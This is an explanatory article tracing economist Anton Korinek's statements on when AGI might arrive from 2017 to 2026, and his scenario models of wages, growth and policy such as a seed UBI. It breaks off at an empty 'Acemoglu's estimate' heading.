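# Anton Korinek on when AGI could arrive and how fast it could change the economy

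## What Korinek has said about the timing of AGI, 2017 to 2026

Anton Korinek is a macroeconomist at the University of Virginia (UVA) who studies how very capable artificial intelligence would affect growth, wages and the distribution of income. He holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, could plausibly arrive within years, and that it would transform the economy quickly. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. He thinks economists and governments should plan for AGI without waiting to be sure. Korinek has been writing about the prospect of AGI since 2017, and his remarks on timing have become more definite. The event whose timing he discusses has also changed, so quotations from 2024 and 2026 may not be forecasts of the same thing.

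### Career, posts and terms

Korinek grew up in Austria, where as a teenager he taught himself to program and studied neural networks, the brain-inspired systems behind most AI today. He wrote his doctorate at Columbia University on financial crises, a subject in heavy demand after 2008. In an interview with the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna where he spent a year, he traced his move to AI to the early 2010s, when AI systems had begun to outperform people at recognizing images and he started to think that AGI might come sooner than many expected. The birth of his first child in 2015 led him to commit to the change. Cole reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026) that Korinek warned his future colleagues he was moving into AI before he joined UVA in 2018.

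At UVA he co-directs the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which he launched in August 2025. By September 2025 he was also on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2026 he took leave from his professorship and became one of the founding hires of the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company. He now heads Anthropic's research on transformative AI.

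Anthropic said that the institute would have access to information available to builders of frontier AI, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026), so Korinek may know things about the pace of progress that outside economists do not. He also works for a firm that gains when investors and customers expect AI to become much more powerful. The job cannot explain most of his remarks on timing, which predate it, though the advisory role overlaps with at least some of those from 2025. Near the front of his slides for a Bank of England keynote in June 2026, *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) stated that the views were his own, rested on research done at UVA and did not necessarily represent Anthropic's. If that disclaimer is accurate, his recent dates do not reveal Anthropic's internal evidence.

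Korinek has used different definitions of AGI. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) defined it as AI that performs intellectual tasks "at or above the human level across domains", which is close to the definition given above. A year later, in an interview with the Richmond Fed's magazine, published as *Anton Korinek* (Sablik 2025), he cited OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He pointed out that much of that work is physical, so OpenAI's definition requires advanced robots as well as software. He told Sablik that transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AGI would qualify, but so would a collection of powerful systems none of which is AGI, so a date for transformative AI is not necessarily a date for AGI.

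### Borrowed dates, 2017 to 2023

Korinek wrote his first major paper on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. It is mostly about who loses when machines replace workers and how taxes could compensate them. It discusses AI that surpasses people only in the final section, which cites other people's predictions of when AGI would arrive. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it as early as 2029. The median expert expected it around 2040 to 2050, and most experts put a 90% probability on its arriving within the century; both figures came from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A minority thought it would never come. Korinek and Stiglitz gave no estimate of their own. They concluded only that, given such predictions, economists had to think seriously about what AGI would mean.

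They then worked through two scenarios, asking readers for "a certain suspension of disbelief." Rich people might buy enhancements to their own intelligence and leave everyone else behind, or autonomous AI systems might compete with people for land and energy until ordinary humans could no longer afford enough of either. The authors were also cautious about the near term in their introduction. They noted that measured productivity had been growing slowly, and listed a sudden jump in productivity growth as one of several possibilities, along with mismeasured statistics and a delay like the one that followed the arrival of computers.

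Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, their slides for a Washington conference, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) set out the techno-optimist view that AI would eventually replace people even at thinking. "We are clearly not there yet", they wrote, and added that AGI would make human labor redundant once somebody developed it. They again gave no date for AGI.

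Korinek's private expectations in those years are known only from his later recollection. He told Sablik that in 2015 he thought AI would become very powerful "within the next couple of decades", potentially in his own lifetime and almost certainly in his daughter's. This range is loose, and "very powerful" is a weaker standard than AGI.

The work that followed analyzed a scenario without predicting when it would happen. *Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work*, a Brookings working paper by Korinek and Juelfs (2022), asked how a society should arrange its institutions if ever more intelligent machines substitute for labor and push down wages. It found that if the value of labor declines while machines produce more income, it becomes optimal to phase out work gradually, starting with the least productive workers. The result holds whether the scenario begins in 2030 or 2130. In March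 2023 slides on the same research, under the same title, Korinek and Juelfs (2023) remarked that other people's predictions of "impending transformative advances" had added fuel to the question.

In September 2022, a couple of months before the public release of ChatGPT, Korinek saw his first demonstration of a modern chatbot. He told Sablik that he was "quite blown away" and realized that general-purpose systems would arrive much sooner than he had expected. He began to ask how he wanted to spend the time left before machines could do better research than he could. He decided to study the economics of advanced AI and to stay at the forefront of using it in his own work.

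Korinek's best-known forecast of 2023 was surprisingly conventional. It came from *Machines of Mind*, an essay about a coming productivity boom that he wrote for Brookings with the economists Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson. It appears to be the forecast he recalled on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), where he said AI would raise annual economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade, partly by making existing work more productive and partly by speeding up innovation. After ten years, the economy would be about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is a big boom by ordinary economic standards, but giving workers better tools would be enough to produce it without AGI.

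### His own dates, from 2024

Korinek followed the progress of language models by using them in his own research. In his first paper on the subject, from the winter of 2022 to 2023, he found them useful for what he called micro tasks, such as summarizing or editing short passages. Late in 2024 he told the Center for AI Policy podcast that the tools now made him at least 25% more productive, up from 10 to 15% a year earlier. He said blind extrapolation would give 35 or 40% for 2025, but warned that such things were hard to foresee. These are one enthusiastic user's impressions of his own output. They are decent evidence that the tools were improving, but little help in predicting how far the improvement would go.

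For that he relied on two other things, the first of which was computing power. In the September 2024 paper he reported that the computation used to train leading AI systems was growing about fourfold a year, while algorithms were becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Together, these give a tenfold annual rise in effective compute. Researchers had found that the accuracy of AI models improves predictably as they receive more computation and data, a regularity known as a scaling law. A scaling law does not by itself yield a date for AGI, since someone still has to guess how much improvement would be enough. Korinek addressed this by comparing AI with biology, saying that leading models were fast approaching the best estimates of the complexity of the human brain.

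He also cited the shortening forecasts of AI researchers. He wrote that in the 2010s their median estimate for AGI was in the second half of the 21st century, citing a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted it in about five years.

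The shift is real but smaller than this comparison suggests. In 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz had cited a different survey-based median from the same decade, 2040 to 2050, and the later forecasts are much closer to that one. Hinton's range of 2028 to 2043 even overlaps it. A survey median also summarizes the views of many researchers, whereas Hinton and Altman are two prominent individuals, and Altman runs a company whose stated aim is to build AGI. Altman's five years end in about 2029, the year that Korinek and Stiglitz had attributed to Kurzweil as the early extreme. Korinek had good reason to take that date more seriously in 2024, when it came from the head of the leading AI company rather than a futurist, but there was still no field-wide consensus on it.

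To keep the economics clear, Korinek took it "as given" in the paper that AGI would arrive within the foreseeable future, in line with Hinton's prediction, and that capable robots would follow soon after. This is an assumption, so it would be a mistake to quote the paper as a prediction of AGI.

His own estimate came in the interview with the Complexity Science Hub. The interview is undated, but it was probably given in autumn 2024, because he mentions the September 2024 paper as recent and says that useful general-purpose AI had been public for less than two years. Asked about the next 20 years, he called it "highly likely, though not an absolute certainty" that AI would be able to perform every human cognitive function within that time. He thought it "probable" that this would happen within a decade, so by about 2034. Of his remarks on timing outside his formal scenarios, this is the closest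 to a proper forecast, because he names the event and gives a degree of confidence for each of two horizons.

Even this forecast is imprecise. Elsewhere in the same interview, Korinek said that AI would likely be able to do any work a remote worker can do "within just a few years". Remote work covers a very large part of people's mental work, so AI that could do all of it, and probably better, would be most of the way to AGI. It is not obvious why the rest should take until the 2030s.

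A few months later, on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Korinek gave a wider range, again for a different event. He said the United States should not yet pay everyone a substantial basic income, because people were still better than AI at many things and the economy needed them to work. That might stop being true in "maybe five years, maybe 20 years", he said, and society might then want some way of distributing income other than wages. When the host asked how fellow economists reacted to his argument, Korinek said that a significant contingent still thought AGI would never happen. He allowed that they might be right, but thought it unlikely that progress would stop.

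### "In some sense" already here: 2025

In April 2025, Korinek spoke at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. "In some sense," he said, "we've reached AGI, subject to context window limits", according to an article from UVA Darden, his business school. The context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once. He gave examples from his own work. OpenAI's o1 model had simplified a difficult equation about interest rates in 53 seconds, while a skeptical co-author needed two and a half hours to reach the same answer by hand. A version of o1 had also written working code for a standard model of economic growth after 34 seconds of reasoning, on a test that every system had failed the year before.

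Everything the model needs for either task fits into its context window, so the two tasks support only the qualified claim that AI could reason at a human level about material in front of it. In the same talk, Korinek said that people still had deeper specialist knowledge and did not wake every morning with a blank memory. He also went on to discuss AGI as something that might arrive in two to five years, so he cannot have meant the same thing by "AGI" both times. A system that cannot carry what it learns from one day to the next lacks something that a great many intellectual tasks require, so by the usual definition of AGI, his April remark should not count as a claim that it had arrived.

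In a 2025 interview with Barbara DeLollis of Harvard Business School, Korinek sets a higher bar for AGI, describing it as AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities across the board rather than matching them. In The Singju Post's transcript, *The $100 Trillion Question*, he first says that "we are just a couple years from it". Pressed later on timing, he is more careful, saying that a couple of years is plausible, that a decade or a little more is "not implausible" either, and that some very smart people think it may never happen. The second answer is better evidence of his views on timing, because he gave it in response to a question about timing, while in the first he was explaining why his research had become urgent.

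In September 2025 Sablik asked Korinek whether transformative AI was inevitable. Korinek replied that nothing is, but that all forces seemed to point toward it. He said it might take a little longer than the leading AI companies expected, but his "personal best guess" was that they were "not too wrong" about the timelines they were announcing. This goes further than calling an early date plausible, because it puts his central estimate close to the companies' forecasts. He did not give a date, but in April he had described AGI within two to five years as the scenario closest to the companies' predictions, which would put his best guess around 2027 to 2030, or slightly later.

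Toward the end of the year, he discussed a different threshold, an "AI takeoff", on a UVA podcast with the mathematician Ken Ono, which UVA Darden wrote up in an undated article. He used the term for the period when AI begins to improve itself rapidly and soon outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. He said it "could be the case" that within six months someone would have the first system capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning it could build better AI systems with little or no human input. He also said that nobody knew when the takeoff would happen or for sure whether it would, "although it looks increasingly likely", and that it might play out over days or over years. The article's headline, that the takeoff "is coming", is more definite than what he said.

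The six months have long since passed, and in April 2026 he still placed self-improving AI in the future, though "probably pretty close". He had said only that it could happen that soon, so this does not prove him wrong. But saying that something could happen soon commits a forecaster to little, so his statements about likelihood deserve more weight than his most striking timelines.

### Where he stood in 2026

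In April 2026, on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Korinek made his clearest statement of likelihood since the Vienna interview. He acknowledged the wide error bars around any estimate but had concluded that some sort of takeoff in the next couple of years was "quite likely". One of the big questions for him was how long AI companies could keep scaling up their systems. Spending on training leading AI systems had roughly tripled every year for about 15 years, and no economy can sustain that for long. If AGI or recursive self-improvement arrives before the money runs short, the takeoff follows. Otherwise progress slows, and human-level AI could take "quite a few years longer". He did not think the slower path was likely. The often-repeated range of three to ten years from the same conversation refers to explosive economic growth, of which he was "relatively certain", not to AGI.

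His slides for the Bank of England two months later were more guarded. He wrote that AI "could soon" outperform people across all cognitive tasks, and listed AGI, transformative AI and the singularity as concepts that "may soon follow". The order is odd, because an AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task is already AGI by his 2024 definition. It suggests that he was now watching for self-improvement, and used AGI as one of several labels for what would come after it.

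Cole's September 2026 profile attributes to Korinek the view that if AI research becomes fully automated, a growth explosion might follow in as little as three years. The three years would begin once the automation is complete, and he gave no date for that. In a video published with the profile, he says without hedging that AI "will completely change our world" in the coming few years. He also says in the video that growth, productivity and unemployment statistics do not yet show any effect of AI.

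That gap matters by the standards Korinek set in the 2024 paper, where he named four kinds of evidence to watch for signs that AGI was near: research breakthroughs, especially any that automate AI research itself; the performance of new products; the spread of AI through the economy; and the behavior of investors. Two years later, he reported that investment in AI had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, while companies were still working out how to use the tools well. Investors were acting as if they expected a large change, but it had not yet shown up in the wider economy.

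Korinek's confidence has changed most clearly over the whole period. In 2017 he treated AGI as a possibility that required suspending disbelief, and he relied on other people's dates for it. By late 2024 he called it probable within a decade, and by 2026 he thought a takeoff quite likely within a couple of years. His dates have moved less than this change in tone implies. In 2015, as he remembers it, he expected something less demanding than AGI within a "couple of decades", or by around 2035. That is within a year or so of the date by which he called AGI probable in 2024. In 2025 he called 2027 plausible and guessed at 2030, both of which are consistent with thinking AGI probable by 2034. His April 2026 remark about a takeoff is the first that seems to require an earlier date, but it concerns when self-improvement starts, and on his account the process could then take anything from days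 to years. His definition of AGI has varied with the occasion, without a trend, from human-level reasoning within a limited window to superiority in all areas.

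## The three scenarios and the weight they give to early AGI

Korinek's scenarios for the economy are more systematic than his remarks in interviews, and some versions include probabilities. In September 2023, *Transformative Advances in AI and Implications for Economic Policy* (Korinek, 2023) charted output and wages for three possible futures without estimating how likely they were. By the end of the year, Korinek had described the same three futures in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article for the IMF's magazine, and given each a "greater than 10 percent" probability, adding that he was highly uncertain.

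In the business-as-usual scenario, AI raises productivity and takes over some cognitive work, but displaced workers move into new jobs that are, on average, more productive than their old ones. In the second scenario, AI improves gradually and becomes AGI after 20 years. In the third, it becomes AGI within five years. Korinek uses "AGI" more broadly than usual, to mean AI that can perform all human work tasks, not just intellectual ones. He calls the 20-year scenario the baseline. Economists often use that word for the outcome they consider most likely, but he did not say this scenario was the most likely.

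### What the 10 percent floor implies

Korinek gives each AGI scenario a probability of more than 10%. If at most one of the three scenarios can come true, this implies a probability of more than 20% for AGI within 20 years and less than 80% for business as usual. These lower bounds do not show which scenario is most likely, since they allow 75% for either business as usual or AGI within five years. The scenarios also don't cover every possibility. AGI might take 40 years, for example, and any probability given to that leaves less for the three scenarios.

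His later wording made it less clear that the scenarios exclude one another. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, published in October 2024, Korinek (2024) again put each scenario above 10%, but he called the slower one "AGI within 20 years". Read literally, this includes AGI within five years, so the two minimum probabilities can't be added together, and his figures would imply only that the chance of AGI within 20 years is above 10%. He probably did mean the two scenarios to be separate, because he described the slower one as a gradual advance over two decades.

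On either reading, the minimum probabilities understate what he believed by then. He said in the Complexity Science Hub interview that AGI within 20 years was "highly likely", which implies that the probability of the business-as-usual scenario is far below 80%.

### Is there a hardest task?

The scenarios rest on two views of human work. On one view, there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over simpler tasks and people have moved on to harder ones, and this could continue forever. On the other view, the brain is a finite computer that turns sensations into actions, thoughts and feelings, and even creativity and intuition are products of computation. So there must be a hardest task that people can do, and machines that can do it can do all the others too.

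Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that the new jobs technology keeps creating only recombine old mental operations. Prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting text, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. A new job will not protect workers if machines can do every part of it.

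The brain is a physical object of limited size, so the second view is probably right in principle, but that doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. If the hardest task is far beyond what machines can do, the economy could look like business as usual for decades, even though the supply of harder tasks is finite. People could also keep some work for themselves indefinitely by choosing not to automate it, as they might with judges or priests. Korinek's probabilities therefore depend on a judgment about how far AI has to go.

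### How the Korinek and Suh model works

Korinek and Suh split all work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to perform each one. This measure often differs from how hard people find the task. Adding up numbers takes a machine very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. Machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, called the automation frontier, and only people can do the rest. The frontier rises by a constant percentage each year. The economy needs tasks of all complexities, and having plenty of one kind does little to make up for a shortage of another.

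Wages rise at first because automating a task raises output and makes the tasks that still need people the bottleneck, so workers who do those tasks become more valuable. But displaced workers also move into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second becomes stronger as human-only tasks run out.

How soon that happens depends on the amount of capital, which includes machines, computers and factories. Automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks, so capital becomes scarcer and labor more abundant. Investment adds capital and makes labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Labor stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. Beyond that point, there are more workers than the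 human-only tasks can usefully employ, so some workers do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

In the paper's calibration, L is 1, K starts at 4.6, and machines can already do 61% of tasks. These values reproduce a labor share of about two-thirds. With that much capital, the tipping point is 4.6/5.6, or 82% of tasks, so wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Under the paper's wage formula, a worker's wage falls from about 1.4 units at the start to 0.5 after the collapse, a little over a third of its initial level.

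Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

- **Business as usual:** Machines take over 1% of the remaining human-only tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in step with it.
- **AGI in 20 years:** Wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years:** Wages collapse after about three years, and growth takes off sooner. The timing is easy to check: the share of tasks that machines can do rises in a straight line from 61% to 100%, so it passes 82% after 2.7 years.
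- **A bout of automation:** Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine as capital catches up.

The IMF article leaves out the fourth case, which is a pity, because it shows that workers could need large-scale support even if AGI never arrives. Even with an endless supply of tasks that only humans can do, wages collapse for good under these parameters if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, because capital cannot grow fast enough to keep up. The business-as-usual scenario is also more fragile than it looks. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of income, wages peaked after about ten years and labor stopped being scarce after 25.

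They also considered a government that slows automation to keep wages growing. In the 20-year scenario, the government would have to intervene after about year 14. Wages would then continue to rise, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output it could have produced.

The 18% growth rate comes from a formula that assumes a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. The formula subtracts 0.10 for depreciation and 0.04 for people's impatience, then divides by 2 for their preference for steady consumption, which gives 0.18. If capital produced 0.3 units instead, the growth rate would be 8%, so the 18% figure should not be taken as a forecast.

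The arrival dates are also assumptions. Korinek and Suh took them from the two ends of Hinton's 5-to-20-year range. Their model helps estimate how wages would change if Hinton were right, but it is not evidence for his range.

### From computing power to dates

In this framework, the date of AGI depends on how far away the hardest task is and how fast the frontier moves. Suppose the frontier has to rise 1,000-fold, a number used here for illustration and not taken from the paper's calibration. If the frontier rises tenfold a year, it reaches the hardest task in three years. If it rises 1.41-fold a year, the pace of Moore's Law (a doubling of chip performance every two years), it takes 20 years. If the frontier has to rise a million-fold, both times double, to six and 40 years.

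Korinek's 2024 estimate of the growth in effective compute was also tenfold a year. He had used the same figure in 2023, and his 2025 figure was only slightly higher. But sustaining that rate would require spending to keep tripling every year, and he pointed out that a single training run could then cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still raise effective compute about 3.5-fold a year, assuming they kept improving at the same pace. A 1,000-fold rise would then take about five and a half years.

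However, a tenfold rise in effective compute does not necessarily move the frontier tenfold. Effective compute measures what goes into training an AI system, while task complexity in the model is the computation needed to perform a task. Scaling laws do not link the two, because Korinek and Suh have no way of converting a system's accuracy into a share of human work. Abilities can also arrive in jumps. In his September 2023 slides, Korinek noted that language models had suddenly become able to translate, rhyme and do math. Other tasks may need something besides computation, such as better robots or a memory that lasts from one day to the next. Another tenfold increase in effective compute could therefore automate a great many tasks or very few.

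### Did the forecast get shorter?

Korinek presented the scenarios again in his April 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2025) put AGI two to five years away in the fast scenario and 10 to 20 years away in the slow one. The table converts these ranges into dates.

| Version | Fast scenario | Date of AGI | Slow scenario | Date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
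| December 2023 | Within 5 years | By December 2028 | 20 years | Around December 2043 |
| October 2024 | Within 3–5 years | October 2027 to October 2029 | Within 20 years | By October 2044 |
| April 2025 | Within 2–5 years | April 2027 to April 2030 | 10–20 years | April 2035 to April 2045 |

The fast scenario's window mostly shifted as time passed, with its latest date slipping by 16 months in the 16 months between the first version and the last. Its earliest date moved up from October 2027 to April 2027, but six months is a small change when the horizons are round numbers. The slow scenario changed more, since it now allowed for AGI in 2035. Korinek gave no probabilities in the April 2025 talk, so the new ranges do not show that he had come to think early AGI more likely. They also omit the years from 2030 to 2035, even though he had told the Complexity Science Hub that AGI was probable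 by about 2034.

A forecast can't be proven wrong if its five-year window restarts with every talk. The fairest deadline for the fast scenario is therefore the original one, December 2028, which is still two years away.

### Planning for several futures at once

Korinek wants governments to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against each scenario, regardless of which is most likely, and to reform whatever would fail. In the IMF article, he compares policymakers to investors, who hold a portfolio of assets because they do not know which will do well.

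In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, a written statement for a US Senate forum in November 2023, Korinek (2023) proposed a "seed UBI" (universal basic income) that would pay a nominal amount at first and scale up automatically if AGI began to displace workers. He argued against paying everyone a substantial income right away because, in the business-as-usual scenario, existing benefits would reach the people who need help at a lower cost. He wanted governments to start early because a system that can pay everyone takes a long time to build. They could also use it in a recession or after a natural disaster. He asked the Senate to set up a commission on the scenarios and to have the Treasury and the health department draw up an operational plan within 12 months.

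It is hard to decide when to raise the payments. Korinek suggested tying them to economic developments, productivity growth and the pace of automation. But productivity also rises in the business-as-usual scenario, where he thinks a large basic income would be wasteful. Wages are a poor early warning because they rise at first in all three scenarios. In the five-year scenario, a government that waited for wages to fall would have very little time to react.

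To tell which scenario is unfolding, Korinek recommends watching productivity and labor statistics as well as benchmarks, investment and adoption. In April 2025, he said his median expectation was that AI agents would noticeably affect productivity and the labor market within 12 months, and that the productivity gain would show up in macroeconomic statistics, though he did not have much confidence in this. In September 2026, he said the statistics did not yet show any effect. This is modest evidence for business as usual, though it would also fit with AI improving quickly and firms being slow to use it.

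One merit of that prediction was that it could turn out wrong. The 10% floor is too vague to test in the same way. If December 2028 passes without AGI, that will be little evidence against having given the fast scenario 11%, or even 40%. Korinek could also change his estimate without changing the floor. He urged governments to have experts update the probabilities regularly, but his own figure was still "greater than 10 percent" ten months later.

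The 10% floor is weak as a forecast but better as a reason to prepare. A precaution against a 10% risk is worth taking if it would save more than ten times its cost when the risk comes true. A seed UBI could plausibly pass that test, because it costs little until the government needs it. An economist who opposes it has to argue that AGI is much less likely than 10%, or that the program would not help. The floor is of little use for more expensive policies, because the right decision could depend on whether the probability is 11% or 70%.

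### The IMF exercise

Korinek tried this approach with policymakers in December 2025, at a two-day workshop held by his UVA initiative and the IMF. The second day was a closed-door scenario exercise, which IMF (2025) described as a collaboration with the Windfall Trust, an organization concerned with AI's economic effects. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) reported the results in April 2026 in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Korinek co-organized the workshop but did not co-write the note.

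About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked in six groups, first assuming that policies stayed the same and then that governments responded. In both of their scenarios, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. The scenarios differ in how quickly society adopts it. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance and a lack of infrastructure slow adoption, and investors begin to doubt the AI companies' projections in 2027. In "runaway diffusion", AI and robots spread through the economy with few restrictions, and in many sectors employers come to see human workers as optional.

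In 2023, Korinek's baseline had AGI arriving after 20 years. Here, even the baseline had expert-level AI within five. The organizers deliberately used the timelines of AI company leaders to prepare for events outside the usual range, so the baseline does not mean that the IMF now expects expert-level AI that soon. Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that these timelines are much faster than those in median economic forecasts. Like the scenarios Anthropic published in September 2026, the two futures have no probabilities attached.

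The participants saw a need for benefits that can expand quickly and do not depend on having a job. This is close to the reasoning behind the seed UBI, although they would consider a universal income only in more extreme cases. Korinek's own argument for a portfolio requires testing whether the same policies would work if AI turned out to be much less powerful, but the exercise could not do this because neither scenario resembled business as usual.

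## His case to economists who dismiss transformative AI, and their replies

Preparing for several futures only makes sense to people who think AGI has a real chance of arriving, and Korinek told Sablik that until very recently "almost nobody" took the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Economists who dismiss it may doubt that AGI is coming, or they may accept that it could come but doubt that it would change much. Korinek answers the first doubt with trends in computing, the warnings of AI researchers and his own experience with AI tools, and the second with arguments from economic history.

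### New jobs for old

The most familiar objection is that workers have feared machines for 200 years and have kept finding new jobs. Economists use the term "lump of labor fallacy" for the idea that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. Korinek agrees that it is a fallacy, but he thinks displaced workers found new jobs because there was always valuable work that machines could not do, and that AGI would by definition leave no such work. He told Sablik that economists have fought the fallacy for so long that they find it "difficult to pivot when the facts change".

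He also finds the historical record less comforting than many of his colleagues do. On the Center for AI Policy podcast, he said that new technology had raised wages enormously over the industrial era, but that the real wages of many American blue-collar workers had fallen over several decades while the rest of the economy more than doubled. He blames automation and, to some extent, globalization, which he counts as a technological advance because it relied on modern shipping and logistics. But a company that moves its factory abroad has not replaced its workers with machines, so the fall in wages is weaker evidence about automation than he suggests.

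The best reply to Korinek concerns what people do with the money that automation saves them. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Trammell (2026) recount that as automated goods became cheap, people spent the savings on services that employed other people. David Ricardo, the 19th-century economist who came to fear that machinery would hurt workers, did not foresee this. Imas and Trammell do not claim that it will happen again. They point out that people could have bought more automated goods instead, and conclude that such things are very hard to predict.

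It could happen again even with AGI, because a machine that can do a job as well as a person is still not a person. Korinek accepts part of this. In his September 2024 paper, he listed eight reasons why some demand for human workers would survive. He thought four would fade with time: slow adoption, know-how that nobody has written down, distrust of machines, and laws that require a human. The other four may last longer. Patients may want a therapist who has felt pain, soccer fans may not care how well robots play, believers may want human clergy, and people may have to judge whether AI is acting in line with human values. He expects even these reasons to weaken as machine services improve. He may be right, but this is a prediction about what people will want, and it does not follow from the definition of AGI.

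### Land, labor and machines

Korinek sets out his longer view of history in three production functions, equations that show what an economy uses to produce its output:

| Age | Production function | Scarce factor | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian, before the Industrial Revolution | Y = A F(T, L) | Land | Close to subsistence |
| Industrial | Y = A F(K, L) | Labor | Up about 20-fold |
| AGI | Y = A F(K, L + M) | Neither labor nor capital | Equal to the cost of a machine that does the same work |

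Y is output, A is the level of technology, and F is the rule that turns inputs into output. T is land, L is human labor, and K is capital such as factories and equipment. M is machines that can replace people (AI computing power and robots), measured by how much human work they can do.

In the Malthusian age, technology barely improved and nobody could make more land. When output rose, the population grew until the land could support no more people, so an extra worker produced only enough to survive. In the industrial age, technology improved quickly and people could build more capital. The number of workers grew much more slowly than the number of machines they could use, so labor became scarce and employers had to pay more for it.

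That scarcity disappears in the third equation. Output depends only on the sum of L and M, so an extra worker adds as much as an extra unit of machine work, and no employer would pay the worker more than the machine costs. Suppose companies in an economy with 100 workers add machines that do the work of another 900. If human and machine work combined still earn two-thirds of national income, the workers' share falls from 67% to less than 7%.

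Korinek's conclusion that wages would fall as machines accumulate does not follow from the equation alone. If companies expanded their factories and equipment as fast as their machine workforce, each worker would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages could then hold steady, or even rise with better technology, while workers' share of income shrank toward zero. For wages to fall, something else must change, such as machines becoming cheaper. Korinek expects that too. He was "certain" that the computing power of a $60,000 Nvidia chip would cost much less within a few years. Restrepo (2025) reached a similar result in a more detailed model of an economy with AGI, where wages converge to the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work and labor's share of income goes to zero.

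Some economists reply that people would always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if machines were better at every task, both sides could gain by specializing in what they do relatively well. Korinek answers that this guarantees some gain from trade, but not a large one. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines at some tasks, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. The analogy applies to wages but not necessarily to incomes, because people, unlike horses, can own the machines or vote to tax them.

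By writing L + M, Korinek assumes that machines, including robots, are perfect substitutes for people. His equation therefore helps show what AGI would do if it arrived, but provides no evidence that AGI is coming.

### Einstein's letter and Rutherford's "moonshine"

Korinek relies on scaling trends and expert warnings for that. He thinks they deserve weight even though they prove nothing. He compares Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI with Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which raised the possibility of atomic weapons when it was very uncertain whether they could be built. In 1933, six years before the letter, the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of harnessing nuclear power "moonshine".

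The comparison is a good warning against trusting a confident dismissal, even from a great scientist. But Korinek chose it knowing that the dismissal had proved wrong, and experts have also predicted too much. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1954, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity too cheap to meter. Hinton himself said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. AI did become very good at reading scans, so Hinton's mistake was mostly about how that would affect the job.

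Rutherford spoke before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, but by the time Einstein wrote in 1939, physicists had a specific mechanism they could test and measure. AI researchers today are in a much better position than Simon was, since they have powerful general-purpose systems and a long record of improvement with scale, but they still have to guess how much more scale AGI would require. Korinek adds that neural networks can in theory perform any information-processing task arbitrarily well, given enough resources and data. That result somewhat weakens the claim that AGI is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can train the right network at an affordable cost.

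Einstein also asked for fairly little in his letter: closer contact between the government and physicists, faster experiments and attention to uranium supplies. It is a good precedent for modest preparation under uncertainty, but it gives little reason to put a high probability on AGI by any particular date.

### Trying the tools

Korinek also tells economists to try the technology themselves. In his April 2025 talk in San Francisco, he advised them to use two or three leading chatbots and compare the results. He spent about an hour a day reading about new developments and still had trouble keeping up. In his 2024 paper, he argued that there was "no good substitute" for such firsthand experience, and noted that PhD students and assistant professors used the tools heavily while older economists lagged behind. An economist who last tried a chatbot two years ago could easily underestimate what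 AI can do now.

It is good advice, but economists are an unusual test case. They work with text, equations and code, which suit language models well, whereas most jobs involve at least some physical work. Experience with the tools also may not change many economists' minds about the economy. Korinek told Sablik in September 2025 that almost all the economists he talked to had come to find the tools very helpful, but surveys since then suggest that most economists still expect fairly ordinary growth.

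### Acemoglu's estimate

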